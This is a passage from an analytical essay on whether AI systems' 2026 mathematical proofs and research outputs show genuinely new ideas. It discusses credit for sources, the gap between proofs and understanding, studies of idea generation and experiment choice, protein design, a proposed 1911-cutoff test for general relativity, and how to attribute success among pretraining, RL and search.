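The length also shows how much the system depended on the checker. Without a checker, a writer who averaged one mistake per million lines would finish 17 million lines without an error about once in 24 million attempts.

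Mathematicians know more about an earlier, weaker result, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI released in October. This hypothesis already implies most of what people wanted from the full Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but this one introduced none. Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He is better placed than most to recognize the existing ideas in the proof, since it partly uses his own techniques.

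### Combination, and one possible exception

The Erdős result follows the same pattern. According to The Decoder, the model used tools from a distant field to solve a problem whose best upper bound had not improved since 1984. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom was a little less surprised once he learned that the result was a disproof, and even less surprised when he saw the construction.

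Some of the problems may have been easier than people thought. Scientific American describes a proof by an OpenAI model that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students spend less time on it, so it stays unsolved. He expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions. A system that tries hundreds of open problems will first solve the ones that only looked hard. This explains some of the early successes better than it explains the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

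The best candidate for a new concept is a code used in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which optimisation problems remain hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often rely on such codes, which are ways of writing an answer with enough redundancy that a checker can catch cheating by reading a few symbols. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years and was reading the proof on the evening OpenAI released it. She wrote that it uses "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes specialists use. This is a first impression, she needed an AI model's help to read the paper, and she still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. But she knows the existing codes well, and hers is the clearest statement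 by an expert that one of these proofs introduces a new kind of object.

Even a specialist can find it hard to say whether a step is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, an expert examines another of OpenAI's proofs and asks whether some wider theory would have made the key calculation obvious. The expert spent an hour putting the question to ChatGPT and still doesn't know. The step came from such a theory if one exists, and may be the beginning of one if not.

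### Uncredited work

A proof that leaves out its sources looks more original than it is. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts examined it, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* but found that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. The finding doesn't weaken the theorem, but it means that some of the ideas in the proof came from earlier researchers rather than the model.

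The mathematician Sophie Huiberts, writing on Tao's blog, says that anyone who proves a theorem has to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) accuses OpenAI of not bothering to do this for the hundreds of results it released on 6 October. Moshkovitz likewise found that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant. Imitation makes such omissions likely, because a model can learn a technique from its training text without recording where it came from. Until specialists have traced the sources, readers can't assume that an idea that looks original in one of these papers is new.

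### Answers that experts did not expect

Most of the conjectures turned out as mathematicians had expected, but two results contradicted their expectations and bear more directly on what imitation can do.

The exponential time hypothesis says that the time needed to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solving the puzzle means finding values for the variables that satisfy a long list of conditions. Researchers generally believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers depend on it. 张 reports that OpenAI's model found a disproof on 16 October and that Lean confirmed it the next day. Two of the three researchers who proposed the hypothesis then joined a team to examine and explain the result, but stressed that their involvement was not an endorsement.

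The other result concerns the exponent $\omega$ of matrix multiplication. The number of operations needed to multiply two large $n\times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$. The school method gives an exponent of 3, Strassen's gives 2.81, and AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications gives 2.79. OpenAI proved in November that the true value is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2. He doubted it but had no strong argument against it. He was most shocked that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, which he had not expected to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the central open problem of the field.

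A model that imitated computer scientists' writing would have answered that the hypothesis was true, and many of the experts it imitated would have said that $\omega$ was 2. Sampling at low temperature takes a vote among them, which would only have made those answers more likely. A reward model trained on their opinions would have given the correct answers low scores. The systems could reach the correct answers because a proof can be checked whether or not anyone already agrees with its conclusion, and Sutton says discovery requires this kind of evaluation. This doesn't show that the techniques in the proofs were new, since a wrong consensus can last for decades when nobody has combined the right known techniques.

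### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, before the largest releases, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) gives a practical reason why understanding matters. People who lack it can't work out what they need to know, so a service that returned only answers would be of little use to them.

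The argument has the same structure as Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. For a long time, solving a famous problem was a good measure of understanding because people could hardly do one without the other. A system rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts can do better on that measure without producing anything a person can follow, so 17 million lines of code is an unsurprising result.

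De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. On this definition, Alpöge's code isn't a proof. That seems too strong, because the theorem is true whether or not anybody can read the derivation, and other mathematicians can safely rely on it. But the definition does help separate ideas from results, because an idea is something people can take to another problem. If nobody extracts the chain of theta lifts from the code, mathematicians will have gained only a theorem. If specialists extract it and use it elsewhere, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's plans, they will also have gained an idea, even though it came from a machine.

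Tao argues that mathematicians should give less prestige to being first and more to digesting proofs, until a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". Wang's note and the exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof are early examples of this digestion, and both appeared within weeks.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Most research ideas begin as a few paragraphs that no program can check. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large blind comparison of such proposals. Forty-nine language processing researchers each wrote one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics in the same format. Another program then evened out the writing style. In 298 reviews, 79 experts rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

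The comparison favored the model in one respect, because most of the researchers had come up with their idea on the spot instead of submitting their best one. The team also had the model generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct, so further sampling eventually produced mostly repeats.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested the ideas by assigning them at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

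Part of the fall is expected because of how the team chose the model's ideas. A ranking program picked them out of thousands for looking good, and choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the scoring. The people's ideas were not selected this way. The result also shows how little a reviewer can tell from a proposal. Silver and Sutton draw the same distinction between judging a cake by its recipe and judging it by eating it. Reports that experts find a model's ideas original should say whether the experts judged the proposals or the results of carrying them out.

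The model in both studies is more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still sound, but it requires a lot of skilled labor. At 100 hours each, 43 projects come to 4,300 hours, or more than two years of work for one person.

### Choosing experiments and designing proteins

A researcher also needs to know which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't do better just by writing better code. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same result. Efficiency on this measure had doubled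 about every three months since December 2025, a roughly tenfold rise in ten months.

This counts against the view that models can generate ideas but can't tell which ones are worth pursuing, because choosing experiments well requires guessing which will be informative before seeing any results. But the measure doesn't distinguish surprising experiments from sensible ones, so a careful researcher with no original ideas could do well on it. It also concerns AI research, where experiments are cheap and the models' training text describes many of them.

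In biology, laboratory tests can check whether a new design works. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins through reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. UA.News, summarising an account in *Nature*, reports that about 11 per cent of the designs bound. At that rate, a laboratory that makes twenty designs has a 90 per cent chance that at least one will bind.

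A random chain of amino acids would hardly ever bind to a chosen target, so the model's proposals make it practical for an ordinary laboratory to find good candidates. The proteins themselves are new, and the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the result doesn't establish whether the model had new ideas about how to design them, because specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and the 11 per cent is the result for the whole system. To judge GPT-6's contribution, one would need to know how many designs bind when the specialised models work on the same targets without GPT-6, and how many when GPT-6 works without them.

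### General relativity from the books of 1911

All these cases leave some doubt about what the model had already read. Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would remove this doubt, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Examiners could recognise the theory at once, even though it would be new to the model.

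Much of the material existed by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Ricci and Levi-Civita had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces by 1900. Astronomers knew that the orbit of Mercury turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allows. In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit is

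$$\Delta\varphi=\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the mass of the Sun, $c$ the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ the size and eccentricity of the orbit. For Mercury this is about $5\times10^{-7}$ radians, and over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 seconds of arc.

A system could therefore check its theory against the figure for Mercury's orbit in its library, but a match would be weak evidence that the theory is right. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall matched Mercury's orbit by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, and later work on the Moon's orbit ruled his law out. A search rewarded for fitting Mercury's orbit would find Hall's law long before it found curved spacetime, because Hall's law takes only one small change to a known formula. Einstein was guided largely by the demand that the laws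 of physics take the same form for every observer. A system would need some reason of that kind to keep searching after it had fitted the number.

People have begun to build models with such cut-offs, though not for this purpose. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025), in *History LLMs*, describe a family of models trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of old text. They want historians to be able to question a model that doesn't know what happened next. The earliest model's training data stops at 1913. The models have four billion parameters, which is far too few for a failure to discover general relativity to be informative. A cut-off of 1913 is also slightly late, because Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory that year.

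A serious test of whether a model trained only on earlier text could discover general relativity would have to keep later knowledge from leaking in. Some scanned books have wrong dates or prefaces added later. The examiners know the answer and could reveal it in their questions. Asking "could gravity be a property of space itself?" would give away more than the hint that led AlphaEvolve to better Nikodym sets. Reinforcement learning on modern physics problems would also expose the model to later ideas, so developers would have to write the training problems from old material. General relativity is also only one case, and a model might miss it but still make other discoveries. A more informative test would use many cut-off dates and count how many later discoveries a model makes from each.

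### Which ingredient deserves the credit

Such a test would also help determine what made the proofs of 2026 possible. Every system behind them started from a model pretrained on human text. Developers then trained the model further, and the system made many attempts, with some way of checking them. One can't tell from a proof which of these three steps made it possible.

Researchers have tested the effects of imitation, RL and search separately in other systems. They have run AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search, AlphaEvolve without evolution, and TTT-Discover without training. They have also compared base models with their RL-trained versions over hundreds of attempts, and controlled exactly which skills small models knew before RL. Nobody has published comparable tests for the proofs of autumn 2026. Aaronson says he doesn't know what role PSI's system played in its proof compared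 with the model inside it. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, since he assumes the company had tried it. If it had, the difference in results could be due to Anthropic's model, PSI's system, the amount of computing or luck.

The human contribution is just as hard to measure. Alpöge chose the direction in the Riemann proof, and a different mathematician using the same model might have chosen one that didn't lead to a proof. One could test this by giving the model his starting point to see whether it finishes the proof alone, then withholding the starting point to see whether it finds one itself.

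The number of failures is missing too. A company that solves 400 problems out of 500 has a very different system from one that solves 400 out of 50,000, even if the published proofs are identical. A single success is also weak evidence of how reliable a system is. If PSI's run was its first, the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any chance of success above 5 per cent. Distinguishing a version of a system that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds a tenth of the time would take about twenty runs of each, or 120 days of computing at three days a run.

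Only the companies can do this for now, because the models aren't public. They would have to use copies saved before the proofs appeared, since later models may have been trained on them. They could run the base model and the RL-trained model in the same system, with the same checker and the same budget. If the base model also found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof but took ten times as many attempts, RL would have made the search faster without being necessary for the discovery. If the base model never found the proof and the trained one did in most of its runs, RL would have made the proof practical to find. If both failed without PSI's system and succeeded with it, most of the credit would go to the search.
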